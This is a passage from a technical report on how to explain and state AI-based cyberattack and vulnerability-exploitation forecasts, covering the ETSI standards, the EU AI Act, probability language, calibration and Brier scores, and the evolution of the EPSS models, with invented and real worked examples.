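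The system must log certain events as it runs, in enough detail to identify what triggered them. The log should include the time, the software versions and the data involved. ETSI's stated aim is to preserve evidence of whether an action was valid when the system took it. That evidence would help the vulnerability manager who has to justify interrupting a payment system.

However, ETSI does not require a detailed record of every decision, since a fast system could overload itself by keeping one. This conflicts with the CAUSE rule, which required an audit trail for every warning. Full records add almost no burden at 32 warnings a month. They are harder to keep for a system that scores every published CVE daily, but it could store the inputs and the model version and regenerate the explanation when someone needs it.

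Designers must also publish the system's expected accuracy. ETSI recommends precision (the share of warnings that were right) and recall (the share of attacks caught), measured on both stored and live data. These measures work less well for probabilities, because the results depend on which probabilities the supplier counts as warnings. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 CVEs a 5% chance of being exploited, and attackers exploit 50 of them, exactly as the probabilities implied. If the supplier counts only forecasts above 10% as warnings, recall is zero and precision is undefined. If it counts everything above 1%, recall is 100% and precision is 5%. ETSI allows other measures as long as the documentation identifies them, so a buyer can instead ask for a comparison of forecast probabilities with outcomes.

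ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European Standard, which gives it a higher formal status. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. A supplier, however, has to comply only if a law or contract refers to the standard.

Under this standard, developers *should* make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, for instance by making the outputs explainable. Developers *shall* also keep an audit trail, which here covers the management of models, datasets and prompts, unlike the audit trail in the CAUSE plan. A supplier could record every change to its model, as the standard requires, and still be unable to list the evidence behind a particular warning. A contract should therefore specify both kinds of record.

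Other provisions are directly useful for explanations. Operators must give users guidance on the system's limitations and the ways it can fail, and must tell them before a model changes. Developers must document where public training data came from and should record the date and time they collected it. If someone later discovers that attackers planted false posts on a forum, the model maintainer can check these records to see whether the posts entered the training data.

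### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but its main duties to make output interpretable apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. As ETSI notes, high-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

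The high-risk category closest to cyber forecasting covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to recital 55 of the 2024 text, components used only for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. An electricity company's tool that only forecasts cyberattacks would therefore fall outside this category, and Article 13 would not require the supplier to explain the tool's forecasts.

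This conclusion is limited because it relies on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law's articles but does not create rights or duties by itself. Because of the word "only", the company would also have to assess the software again if it used its forecasts to control the power supply or rated employees by how likely they were to leak data. The Act has a separate high-risk category for systems that monitor and evaluate workers. This analysis follows the 2024 wording, so a legal team should check the Act as amended before relying on it.

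### The case for requirements specific to security

General principles may not cover what is unusual about security. Paredes, Teze and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Importance of Domain-specific Explanations in AI-based Cybersecurity Systems* that security data change constantly, that analysts have little time, that readers range from novices to experts, and that adversaries interfere. The problems they consider include forecasts, such as whether the software on a company's computers is at risk of attack.

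They derive five requirements from these conditions. An explanation should take account of time, because evidence that supported a forecast in the morning may be out of date by evening. It should identify what is abnormal, since twenty posts about Debian mean little on a forum that gets that many every day but considerably more on one that usually gets three. People should be able to understand the explanation and interact with it. It should also reveal inconsistencies in the data, such as when two lists of exploited vulnerabilities disagree about the OpenEMR flaws. Finally, it should deal with uncertainty.

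Paredes and colleagues compared 17 explanation methods with this list and found that none met the first four requirements. Ten of the 17, including SHAP and LIME, dealt with uncertainty in some way. The comparison supports their claim that researchers had neglected security, but a system using those methods could still meet the requirements. For example, SHAP does not track when evidence expires, but the software around it can print a date beside each item. Most of the 17 methods also were not specific to security. Paredes and colleagues reached their requirements by argument and did not test them on analysts, though the requirement to show what is normal matches analysts' need to compare a forecast with the usual rate.

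### Who should see what

Attackers also benefit from good explanations. *Explainable Security* (Viganò and Magazzeni, 2018) includes a system's attackers among the people who may want an explanation, along with its designers, users, analysts and defenders, and one person can have more than one of these roles. The paper gives the example of a login page that explains that a user does not exist, which helps an honest person notice that she mistyped her name but also shows an attacker which names to stop trying.

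An explanation of a forecast can reveal how the organisation gathers intelligence. If an explanation that names a forum and quotes a post leaks, the forum's administrators can look for the account that copied the post. Attackers who learn that mentions of Debian set off warnings could avoid the word, or use it every day until analysts ignore the warnings. A list of the unpatched machines that make a forecast relevant would be even more useful to them.

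Some of the details that analysts most need are also the most revealing. If an explanation shows that a forecast depends mainly on published exploit code, for example, an attacker learns to keep such code private. ETSI's security standard recommends that developers check whether outputs would let users reverse engineer non-public parts of the model. A detailed audit trail can allow this. In the model that adds up signals, a reader who sees that 20 posts added 2 to the total can work out that the multiplier is 0.1. After a few such audit trails, she could rebuild much of the model.

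Viganò and Magazzeni point out that withholding details also has a drawback, because it leaves an explanation incomplete and readers may ignore it. They call for a reasonable trade-off but do not work out what it should be.

The needs of the four jobs around a SOC suggest a starting point for deciding who should see which parts of a forecast's explanation. Only the threat intelligence analyst has to see the original posts, and only the model maintainer needs the exact inputs and multipliers. The list of affected machines should go to the vulnerability manager but not to other organisations that receive the forecast. Where one person does several of these jobs, these divisions matter less within the company than between it and other organisations.

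When a reader cannot see a source, the explanation can still describe it. Intelligence agencies use source descriptors for this purpose, and a SOC could write "a forum whose members have previously sold working exploits" in place of the forum's name. Almukaynizi and colleagues similarly protected their data provider by calling the company Armstrong. The explanation should also mark what is missing and name someone who can see it, so an analyst with doubts knows whom to ask.

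### A checklist for explanations

The table combines these requirements. It distinguishes ETSI's specification on explicability from its standard on security.

| An explanation should provide | Supported by | Conflict or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The event, the target and the time window | IARPA, ODNI | An exact target can reveal a weak system |
| A probability, separate from the strength of the evidence | ODNI; Paredes and colleagues on uncertainty in general | IARPA required only the probability |
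| The normal level for comparison | Paredes and colleagues | The normal level may itself be changing |
| The evidence for this forecast, with dates and contributions | IARPA on evidence and weights; *ICD 206* on citations | Kazakova and colleagues accept a general account for some models; ETSI on security warns against revealing the model |
| The quality of the sources, including disagreements between them | ODNI, Paredes and colleagues, ETSI on explicability | Details can identify a secret source |
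| The model's actual reasons | Phillips and colleagues | The ISO/IEC draft also accepts a justification that the model did not use |
| Assumptions, alternatives and signs that would change the estimate | ODNI | Attackers can learn which signs to avoid |
| What changed since the last forecast, and why | ODNI; IARPA on linking warnings; ETSI on security on model updates | None found |
| The limits of the system | Phillips and colleagues, ETSI on security | ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements |
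| The accuracy of past forecasts | ETSI on explicability | Precision and recall suit yes-or-no warnings better than probabilities |
| The main point first, with detail on demand | ODNI on the main point; Kazakova and colleagues on expandable detail | Phillips and colleagues note that brevity can reduce accuracy |
| Relevance to the reader's systems and options | ODNI | A forecast for many organisations cannot include this |
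| A stored record, with a responsible person | ETSI on explicability | IARPA required a trail for every warning; ETSI does not require full detail for every decision |
| Only what each reader may see | Viganò and Magazzeni, ETSI on security | Withholding details makes the explanation incomplete |

A warning that reads only "Threat level high, confidence 0.8" puts something like a main point first and reveals no secrets, but it meets almost none of the other requirements. The 0.8 could be the probability of an attack, the reliability of the sources or the share of similar warnings that were right. The warning also gives no event or time window, so nobody can check it afterwards. A forecast of an 80% chance of a malicious email within seven days would get an IARPA probability score of 0.96 if the email arrived and 0.36 if it did not. The score would have no meaning if the 0.8 measured the reliability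 of the sources.

The next table shows what a warning based on the Debian rule could have provided instead, for a day in August 2017. The July accuracy figures and the rule's probability are real, and the other details are invented.

| Missing from the bare warning | What the analyst could have seen |
|---|---|
| Event, target and time | A malicious email will reach Armstrong on Thursday 10 August |
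| Probability | 40% to 50% |
| Strength of the evidence | Weak: the rule comes from 20 earlier cases |
| Normal level | In July, warnings sent at random were right about 42% of the time |
| Evidence | Three posts mentioning Debian on Monday 7 August |
| Source quality | Authors unknown; two of the posts repeat the first |
| Assumption | The past pattern still holds; if not, use the normal level |
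| Alternative | The authors are discussing a new release of Debian |
| Change | First warning for this date |
| Limits | The rule covers malicious email and no other attacks |
| Past accuracy | In July, 10 of 32 email warnings were right, and 14 of 24 attacks had no matching warning |
| Options | Check the mail logs on Thursday and stop on Friday |
| Record | Rule version and input data saved; the model maintainer is responsible |
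| Access | The threat intelligence analyst can open the original posts |

The fuller version is much less alarming because it shows that the rule's probability is barely above the normal level and that warnings of this kind had recently been right less often than the rule implied. An analyst who saw only "threat level high" might have spent two extra hours on the mail logs, whereas with the added information she could reasonably treat Thursday as an ordinary day.

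## Stating what is forecast and how likely it is

The reasons for a forecast are of little use if the forecast is vague. "Attackers may soon exploit the new flaw in our file-transfer software" could mean several things, and nobody could prove it wrong. To make it testable, the writer has to specify the event, the target, the time window, the source that will settle the outcome, and the probability. The table revises the warning one step at a time, using invented details.

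| Step | Problem | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Exploit" could mean writing attack code, trying it on someone or breaking in | Attackers may soon try to use CVE-A against our file-transfer software |
| Target | "Our" could mean the company's own server or the product in general | Attackers may soon try to use CVE-A somewhere in the world |
| Time window | "Soon" never ends | Attackers may try to use CVE-A somewhere in the world between 7 December 2026 and 5 January 2027 |
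| Source | Lists of exploited flaws disagree | By 19 January 2027, VulnCheck's list may show that attackers tried to use CVE-A somewhere in the world between those dates |
| Probability | "May" fits any chance above zero | There is a 6% chance that VulnCheck's list will show this by 19 January |

The two weeks after the window closes allow for late reports. If the list still has no entry on 19 January, the event counts as not having happened, although attackers may have used the flaw unnoticed. It is best to agree on this rule before anyone interrupts a service because of the forecast.

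The vulnerability manager cares most about her own server, but one server rarely has enough history to support a probability estimate. The writer can forecast exploitation worldwide and separately state what the company knows about its own exposure, such as whether the server accepts connections from the internet.

A stated window also lets an analyst work out the risk of waiting. If the daily risk is constant, a 20% chance over 30 days means about a 7% chance over the first ten (1 − 0.8^(1/3)). The risk may be uneven, for example if someone publishes working exploit code in the first week. A forecaster who expects this should give a separate figure for the earlier days.

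### What event does EPSS predict?

In a critique of an early version of EPSS, CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the phrase "the probability that _____" needs completing. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* define the event as any observed attempt to exploit the CVE in the next 30 days. This includes failed attempts but excludes successful attacks that nobody observes. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, explain that the observations for the third version came from four organisations' networks of sensors and decoys. Most of these detect attacks by matching them to known patterns, so they can miss attacks that don't match one.

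FIRST also advises that evidence of current exploitation should override the score. A vulnerability manager who sees a 4% forecast beside a credible report of attacks should rely on the report.

Researchers often check EPSS against the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, known as KEV, but a KEV listing is a different event from the one EPSS forecasts. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) report in *Vulnerability Management Chaining* that a listing requires clear evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on how to fix the flaw. Staff update the catalogue by hand, usually on US working days (*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, 2026), so an entry can appear days after the evidence. The third version of EPSS also used KEV listings as one of its inputs.

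The difference can change whether a forecast counts as correct. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) traces the scores of CVE-2025-68613, which appeared on 19 December 2025. Thirty days later, EPSS gave it a 63.8% chance of exploitation. KEV added it on 11 March 2026, more than three weeks after that forecast's window had closed. Judged by the listing date, exploitation did not occur within the window. But KEV records when an entry was added, not when the attacks began, so EPSS's partners may have seen attempts well within the window.

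The choice of event also changes the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the event normally happens.

| Event | Share of CVEs |
|---|---|
| Sensors saw at least one attempt between July 2016 and December 2022 (Jacobs and colleagues) | 6.4% of all published CVEs |
| Exploitation became known within 31 days of publication (Garrity) | About 0.6% of CVEs from the first half of 2026 |
| KEV added the CVE between 31 and 210 days after publication (Martinuz and Ceravolo) | 0.10% of CVEs from mid-March to December 2025 |

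The first figure is about 60 times the last. If someone reports a 6% EPSS score as a "6% chance of a KEV listing", the forecast will probably be far too high. Likewise, if the 6% in the rewritten warning about CVE-A came from EPSS, the forecaster would have to adjust it before using VulnCheck's list to check whether the forecast came true. Readers cannot check for themselves whether the event EPSS forecasts has occurred, because some of its commercial partners do not allow FIRST to share their data.

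### Probability, rank and confidence

EPSS publishes each probability with a percentile, which is the share of CVEs with the same score or a lower one. In the March 2022 scores used in Romanosky and Jacobs's *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, a CVE with a 10% chance of exploitation was at about the 88th percentile. A reader who sees only "88th percentile" may think exploitation is nearly certain, while one who sees only "10%" may not realise that few CVEs score higher. Romanosky and Jacobs recommend giving both, with the probability first, as in "15.3% (92nd)".

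A CVE can rank in the top tenth and still be unlikely to be exploited. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security's June 2026 announcement of the current version, reports more than 318,000 scored CVEs, so the top tenth contains about 32,000. It also reports a test score of 0.025 for a random guess. If the company used the same measure as Jacobs and colleagues, attackers exploited 2.5% of the CVEs in the test. At that rate, about 8,000 of the scored CVEs would be exploited. Even if all of them were in the top tenth, the average chance of exploitation there would be only 25%.

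Percentiles also depend on the comparison group. If a vulnerability manager ranks only the CVEs on her own network, a flaw's percentile may change considerably while its probability stays the same. She can combine probabilities but not percentiles. If a server has 40 flaws, each with a 2% chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them somewhere in the world is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. This assumes that the 40 outcomes are independent, which is doubtful if the flaws all affect one vendor's products. The 55% figure is not the chance that this server will be attacked.

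Confidence in the evidence is a third quantity, which a range can partly express. For a 45% chance estimated from 20 earlier bursts of forum posts, a standard 95% interval runs from about 26% to 66%. With 200 bursts, it runs from about 38% to 52%. The analyst could read: "The chance of an attack is 45%. The estimate comes from 20 past cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%." This is more informative than "medium confidence", but the interval accounts only for the small number of cases, not for planted posts or changes in attackers' habits.

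Leaving confidence unexplained has a poor record in intelligence estimates. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it. EPSS avoids confidence labels but gives no range around its probabilities, so readers cannot tell which scores are based on many similar cases.

### Words and numbers

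Intelligence reports often express probability in words. ICD 203, the ODNI directive on analytic standards, gives two sets of terms for this and strongly discourages analysts from mixing them.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
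| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some cyber teams have adopted these terms. The threat intelligence team at the Center for Internet Security uses the same ranges, according to the center's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*. Other scales assign different ranges. NATO uses "likely" for 60% to 90%, so an 85% forecast is "likely" on its scale and "very likely" on ODNI's.

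Readers without the table in front of them supply their own numbers. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed statements from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public and asked what range of probabilities the reports' writers had in mind. The researchers measured how much each answer overlapped with ODNI's range. For example, an answer of 1% to 15% for "very unlikely" shares 10 percentage points with ODNI's range of 5% to 20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 53%.

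The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who saw the range in brackets after them. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the words, helped much less, possibly because readers didn't open them. In an earlier study of climate reports that Wintle and colleagues cite, participants opened a linked table only about one time in eight. A SOC that prefers words should therefore print the number beside them every time.

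There seems to be no comparable experiment with readers of cyber threat intelligence, but CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* describes a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on "possible" or "might", and the policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts. If the same happens in a company, a vulnerability manager may read "likely" as 60% when the threat intelligence analyst who wrote it meant 75%.

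Software that passes on a warning can also distort it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models gave the same likelihood phrase a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they rated as true. An AI assistant that turned "unlikely" back into a number could therefore change the forecast. foo.be's *Automation and Estimative Language* (2017) proposes storing likelihood and confidence as machine-readable labels in MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information. Storing the original percentage in its own field would preserve more detail than a label.

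*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers did, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. "Unlikely" can sound like advice to do nothing, but a 5% chance of losing a payment system may well justify action. It is therefore safer to give a forecast's probability as a number and write the recommendation separately.

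ODNI's scale is particularly unsuitable for CVEs. Romanosky and Jacobs found that the vast majority of CVEs scored below 10%, which puts them in the scale's two lowest rows. A new CVE whose forecast rose from 1% to 4.9% would stay at "almost no chance" even though the risk had nearly quintupled, and the 0.6% base rate for new CVEs is too low to appear on the scale. Romanosky and Jacobs also point out that coarser labels such as "high" and "low", with a cut-off at 50%, would give different labels to scores of 49.9% and 50.1%, which are practically the same.

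### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, the model maintainer groups past forecasts by probability and compares each group's average with the share of events that happened. Groups of low-probability forecasts need to be large. If 100 CVEs each have a 2% chance of exploitation, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 13% chance that attackers will exploit none of them.

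The Brier score is the mean of (p − o)² across a set of forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. IARPA's probability score was 1 − (p − o)². The table shows five invented warnings.

| Forecast | Attack? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 40% | No | 0.16 |
| 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
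| 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 10% | No | 0.01 |
| **Mean** | | **0.188** |

More than two-thirds of the total comes from the attack that the forecaster rated at 20%. A forecaster who knew only the base rate, and so gave every warning a 40% chance, would have scored 0.24. The invented forecaster did better, with 0.188, though five cases are too few to prove much.

When events are rare, almost any low forecast scores close to zero. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data, 40 of 38,368 CVEs later entered KEV. The next table applies three invented models to those totals.

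| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gives every CVE a 0% chance | 0.00104 |
| Gives every CVE a 5% chance | 0.00344 |
| Gives 100 CVEs a 20% chance, correctly, and the rest about 0.05% | 0.00094 |

All three scores look excellent, even though the first model never issues a warning and the second model's forecasts imply about 1,918 listings when there were only 40. The third model puts half of the listings into a group of 100 CVEs, which would be extremely useful to a vulnerability manager, but it scores only 0.0001 better than the first.

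A supplier that advertises a Brier score should therefore also report the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Here that score is also about 0.00104, and the third model improves on it by 10%, a relative improvement called the Brier skill score. The supplier should also provide the calibration table and show how many of the exploited CVEs were near the top of its ranking, because the 10% figure still understates how useful the third model is.

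Ranking tests cannot replace a calibration check. Empirical Security's test measures how well a model ranks exploited CVEs above the others, and version 5 scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4. Halving every probability would leave the ranking and the score unchanged but make the probabilities wrong. The company says it also improved calibration in version 5, but its announcement gives no calibration figures.

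### When scoring systems disagree

A vulnerability manager usually sees EPSS alongside other scores for the same flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four systems to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. SSVC is a decision tree that recommends one of four levels of urgency. The Exploitability Index uses a flaw's description and the product's history to estimate how exploitable the flaw is. The fourth system was EPSS, which had not yet scored 142 of the flaws.

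The systems hardly agreed. The researchers divided the scores into bins and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Every pair of systems scored between −0.01 and 0.03. Only five flaws appeared in all four top-100 lists.

The kappa values exaggerate the conflict between CVSS and EPSS. The researchers compared the two systems using ten bins of equal width, so an EPSS score of 10% fell near the bottom even though it is higher than most CVEs' scores. CVSS scores, by contrast, cluster near the top of their scale. The two systems could therefore rank every flaw in the same order and still show little agreement by this method. Their rankings had a weak to moderate correlation. The small overlap between the top-100 lists is better evidence of a real difference. Some difference is reasonable because CVSS measures severity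 and EPSS estimates the likelihood of exploitation.

Koscinski and colleagues also looked up the past EPSS scores of all 1,226 CVEs then in KEV, using one score per month from May 2021 to December 2024. Only 244 of them (19.9%) had reached 50% before KEV listed them. Another 275 (22.4%) had no score before then. They conclude that EPSS often fails to flag exploited vulnerabilities in advance.

The 19.9% alone does not support that conclusion. If 10,000 CVEs each have a 2% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 200 of them, and a perfectly calibrated model will have rated none of the 200 as likely. If another 100 CVEs each have a 50% chance, attackers will exploit about 50 of those. Only 50 of the 250 exploited CVEs, or 20%, will then have had a score of 50% or more, which is almost exactly the share Koscinski and colleagues found.

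The result is therefore compatible with good calibration, but it does not show that EPSS was calibrated. Testing that would require the scores of CVEs that attackers did not exploit, and EPSS's own outcome data instead of KEV dates. Monthly scores can also miss a sharp rise shortly before a listing, and the period covers only the first three versions of EPSS. The 275 CVEs without scores are a simpler limitation, because the monthly data gave vulnerability managers no EPSS forecast for them.

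Vulnerability managers rarely need to wait for a 50% chance before acting. Shimizu and Hashimoto used a threshold of 8.8% in their method for choosing which flaws to fix urgently. Many teams work down a ranked list until they run out of time, so the ranking matters more to them than whether any score passes 50%.

Martinuz and Ceravolo tested this use of the scores. They ranked CVEs 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% and counted how many entered KEV in the following 180 days. For the 2025 CVEs, EPSS's list included 16 of the 40 that entered KEV, CVSS's list included five, and a random list of the same length would have included about two. CVSS gave 3,743 CVEs the same score of 9.8, but its list had room for only 1,678 of them, so most of the list depended on the rule for breaking ties. Even the best choice among the tied CVEs would have brought its total to at most nine.

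For the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS list included four of the 11 later listings and the EPSS list included three, but a different way of breaking ties could have reversed the order. With so few cases, this is weak evidence about which is better. More than half of the later listings in each period were missing from both lists, so a low rank on both EPSS and CVSS does not make a flaw safe to ignore.

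When the scores differ, an explanation can show each one with what it measures, because their average would have no clear meaning. For example, it could read "Severity if exploited: 9.8 out of 10 (CVSS). Chance of an observed attempt in the next 30 days: 2% (EPSS)." Readers can then see that the flaw would be serious but that attackers will probably not try to exploit it in the next month.

### Reporting a changed forecast

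An update should give the old value, the new value, the date of each, and the reason for the change. The forecast for CVE-2025-68613 rose from 3.5% on 26 December 2025 to 63.8% on 18 January 2026. The archived files for both dates carry the same model version, so the rise came from new information about the flaw. Over the same period, the CVSS score that Martinuz and Ceravolo used fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because their rules switched to a rating from a different organisation. A vulnerability manager who saw only the CVSS scores might have thought the flaw had become less serious.

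When a score changes after a supplier installs a new model, the best way to separate the effect of the model from that of new evidence is to run both versions on the same day's data. Suppose a CVE scores 4% under version 4 on 14 June and 7% under version 5 on 15 June. If version 4 gives 5% on 15 June, new evidence added one percentage point and the new model added two. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* describes a paid service that makes this comparison easier by supplying scores from different versions separately, with the time of each calculation. The update could then read: "Up from 4% to 7%. New evidence added 1 point and the change from version 4 to version 5 added 2."

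A forecast can also change just because time has passed. The forecast for CVE-A has a fixed window, so its probability should fall as days pass without exploitation. If the probability was 6% over 30 days and the daily risk is constant, it will be about 2% with ten days left. EPSS instead starts a new 30-day window every day, so its score can stay at 6% indefinitely. If an analyst receives both kinds of forecast, each update should include the end date, or she may mistake a drop caused by the shrinking window for a sign that the threat has eased.

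## Getting the reasons out of the model

The most direct way to explain a forecast is to show the calculation, which works if the model is simple enough for a person to follow. EPSS began as a readable model and became an opaque one, so its history is useful for comparing the two.

### EPSS version 1

In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) forecast whether attackers would exploit a CVE within 12 months of its publication. They trained the model on 25,159 CVEs published between June 2016 and June 2018, of which attackers had exploited 921 (3.7%). They wanted companies to be able to run the model in a spreadsheet and trace any change in a score to a particular feature, because IT staff and business managers would also have to act on the scores.

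The researchers started with more than 3,500 candidate features, most of them vendor names. They dropped rare features and any that no exploited CVE had, asked experts to review the rest, and then used a statistical method that penalises every extra feature. Sixteen remained: seven vendors, two kinds of exploit code, six properties of the flaw, and the number of references in the CVE's record (links to web pages about the flaw).

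The model is a logistic regression, which works in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The model adds up contributions to the natural logarithm of the odds and converts the total to a probability:

log odds = −6.18 + the contributions of the CVE's features

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

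A CVE with none of the 16 features has log odds of −6.18, or a 0.2% chance. Jacobs and colleagues worked through the calculation for BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop that prompted a rare public warning from the US National Security Agency.

| BlueKeep's features | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value for every CVE | −6.18 |
| The product is Microsoft's | +2.44 |
| An attack toolkit includes a ready-made exploit ("weaponised") | +2.00 |
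| Someone has published exploit code | +1.50 |
| The record has ten references (1.01 × ln 11) | +2.424 |
| The flaw lets an attacker run code | +0.57 |
| The attacker can be remote | +0.23 |
| **Log odds** | **2.984** |

Log odds of 2.984 give a probability of 95.2%, the highest score of any CVE in the year after the training data ended.

A vulnerability manager can question this forecast without asking the supplier. If she finds that the weaponised exploit doesn't work, she subtracts 2.00 from the log odds, which leaves 0.984, or a probability of about 73%. If the other published code is also fake, the log odds fall to −0.516 and the probability to 37%. The table is faithful because it is the model's own calculation.

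An analyst may still find parts of the explanation hard to interpret. Attackers had exploited 11.7% of the CVEs that involved memory corruption, about three times the average, yet the model subtracts 0.20 for memory corruption. This is probably because such flaws are common in Microsoft and Adobe products, and those vendors' contributions already account for the extra risk. The −0.20 is also too small to distinguish statistically from zero. "Memory corruption lowered this forecast" would be a faithful explanation, but a security specialist would probably think it was a mistake.

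### What a contribution of 2.00 means

A contribution of 2.00 always multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. Its effect on the probability depends on where the CVE started.

| Probability before | Probability after adding 2.00 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 45.1% | 35.1 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 72.8% (BlueKeep) | 95.2% | 22.4 |
| 95% | 99.3% | 4.3 |

An analyst who learned from BlueKeep that a weaponised exploit "adds 22 points" would badly overestimate its effect on a CVE that started at 1%. Most readers don't think in log odds either, so "+2.00" alone would mean little. Giving both probabilities is clearer: "The weaponised exploit raised this forecast from 73% to 95%."

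The effects of removing individual features cannot be added together, however. Removing each of BlueKeep's six features in turn, and restoring it before removing the next, produces falls in probability that total about 104 points. The six features together raised the forecast by only 95 points, from 0.2% to 95.2%. A supplier can list contributions in log odds, which can be added together, or show how the probability changes when one feature changes, which is easier to understand. If it shows changes in probability, it should warn readers not to add them together.

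### Rules learned from hacker forums

DARKMENTION, the system behind the warnings to Armstrong, is readable in a different way, because its forecasts come from if-then rules. It searches forum posts for CVE identifiers and looks up which products each CVE affects, so a post can count as a mention of Debian without naming it. It also looks up which state-backed hacking groups are known to favour each flaw. If the product or the group matches a rule's condition, the system issues a warning.

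Each rule has a condition, a type of attack, a delay in days and a range of probabilities. The software estimates the probability as the share of days meeting the condition that were followed by an attack after exactly that delay. Suppose, with invented counts, that forum users mentioned Debian on 100 days, and that a malicious email reached Armstrong exactly three days after 45 of them. The estimate is 45%. Almukaynizi and colleagues base the range on the standard deviation, which here is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about five percentage points. One standard deviation on each side of the estimate gives the range in their example, 40% to 50%.

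The software keeps a rule only if the bottom of its range is above the usual rate of attacks. The Debian rule would qualify if malicious emails arrived on 30% of all days, but not if they arrived on 42%. An analyst who sees a rule therefore knows that attacks were more common after such posts in the past data, and can check the count.

Almukaynizi and colleagues used F1 to compare DARKMENTION with the random baseline:

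F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Armstrong's emails in July 2017, DARKMENTION had a precision of 10/32 and a recall of 10/24, which gives an F1 of 0.357, compared with 0.271 for the baseline. The average gains of 45% and 57% for the two companies sound large because the scores started low. Mean F1 rose from about 0.19 to 0.28 for Armstrong and from 0.26 to 0.41 for the second company. DARKMENTION did worse than the baseline in three of the 17 test periods. Its highest F1, 0.667, came from a week with two warnings and one attack, so luck could have had a large effect.

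In live use, the warnings came an average of three days before the attacks. The delay in the rule also gives the analyst an exact date, which EPSS does not provide.

Even a readable rule may not fully explain a warning. If several rules predict the same type of attack on the same company on the same day, the software uses the one with the highest probability, so an analyst who reads that rule may not learn that others also matched. Before a warning reached the SOC, another program merged DARKMENTION's output with that of other models and filled in missing fields. The audit trail covered this step, but if the merging program changed the probability, the rule would not explain the number the analyst received.

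### From 16 features to 1,477

Version 2 of EPSS, which FIRST released in February 2022, replaced the equation with XGBoost, software that builds many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has published exploit code, and the answers lead to a number. XGBoost trains each new tree to correct the errors that remain from the earlier ones, then adds up the numbers from all the trees.

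Version 2 used 1,164 features and version 3, released in March 2023, used 1,477. Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 with 65 rounds of trees, each up to 20 questions deep, so a single score can depend on the answers to as many as 1,300 questions, although many trees will stop sooner.

Trees can represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. In version 1, published exploit code adds 1.50 to the log odds of every CVE. In a tree, the same code can matter a lot for a flaw that anyone can reach over the internet and hardly at all for one that requires physical access. Trees therefore don't have one coefficient per feature that an analyst can read. FIRST's FAQ, written when version 3 was current, calls the question of how the scores are derived "relatively difficult to answer" for this reason.

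Jacobs and colleagues tested all three versions by comparing each one's scores for 1 December 2022 with the CVEs that attackers tried to exploit in the next 30 days. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Each point on the curve gives the precision and recall for the CVEs scoring at or above a given threshold. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random one has an area close to the base rate, which was about 0.04 in this test.

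| Model | Type | Area |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS version 3 | Formula for severity | 0.051 |
| EPSS version 1 | Logistic regression, 16 features | 0.300 |
| EPSS version 2 | Boosted trees, 1,164 features | 0.429 |
| EPSS version 3 | Boosted trees, 1,477 features | 0.779 |

A vulnerability manager using version 1, at the threshold that best balanced its precision and recall, would have had to fix 2.9% of all published CVEs to cover 31% of those that attackers exploited. With version 3, she would have fixed 3.5% and covered 68%.

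### How much accuracy does readability cost?

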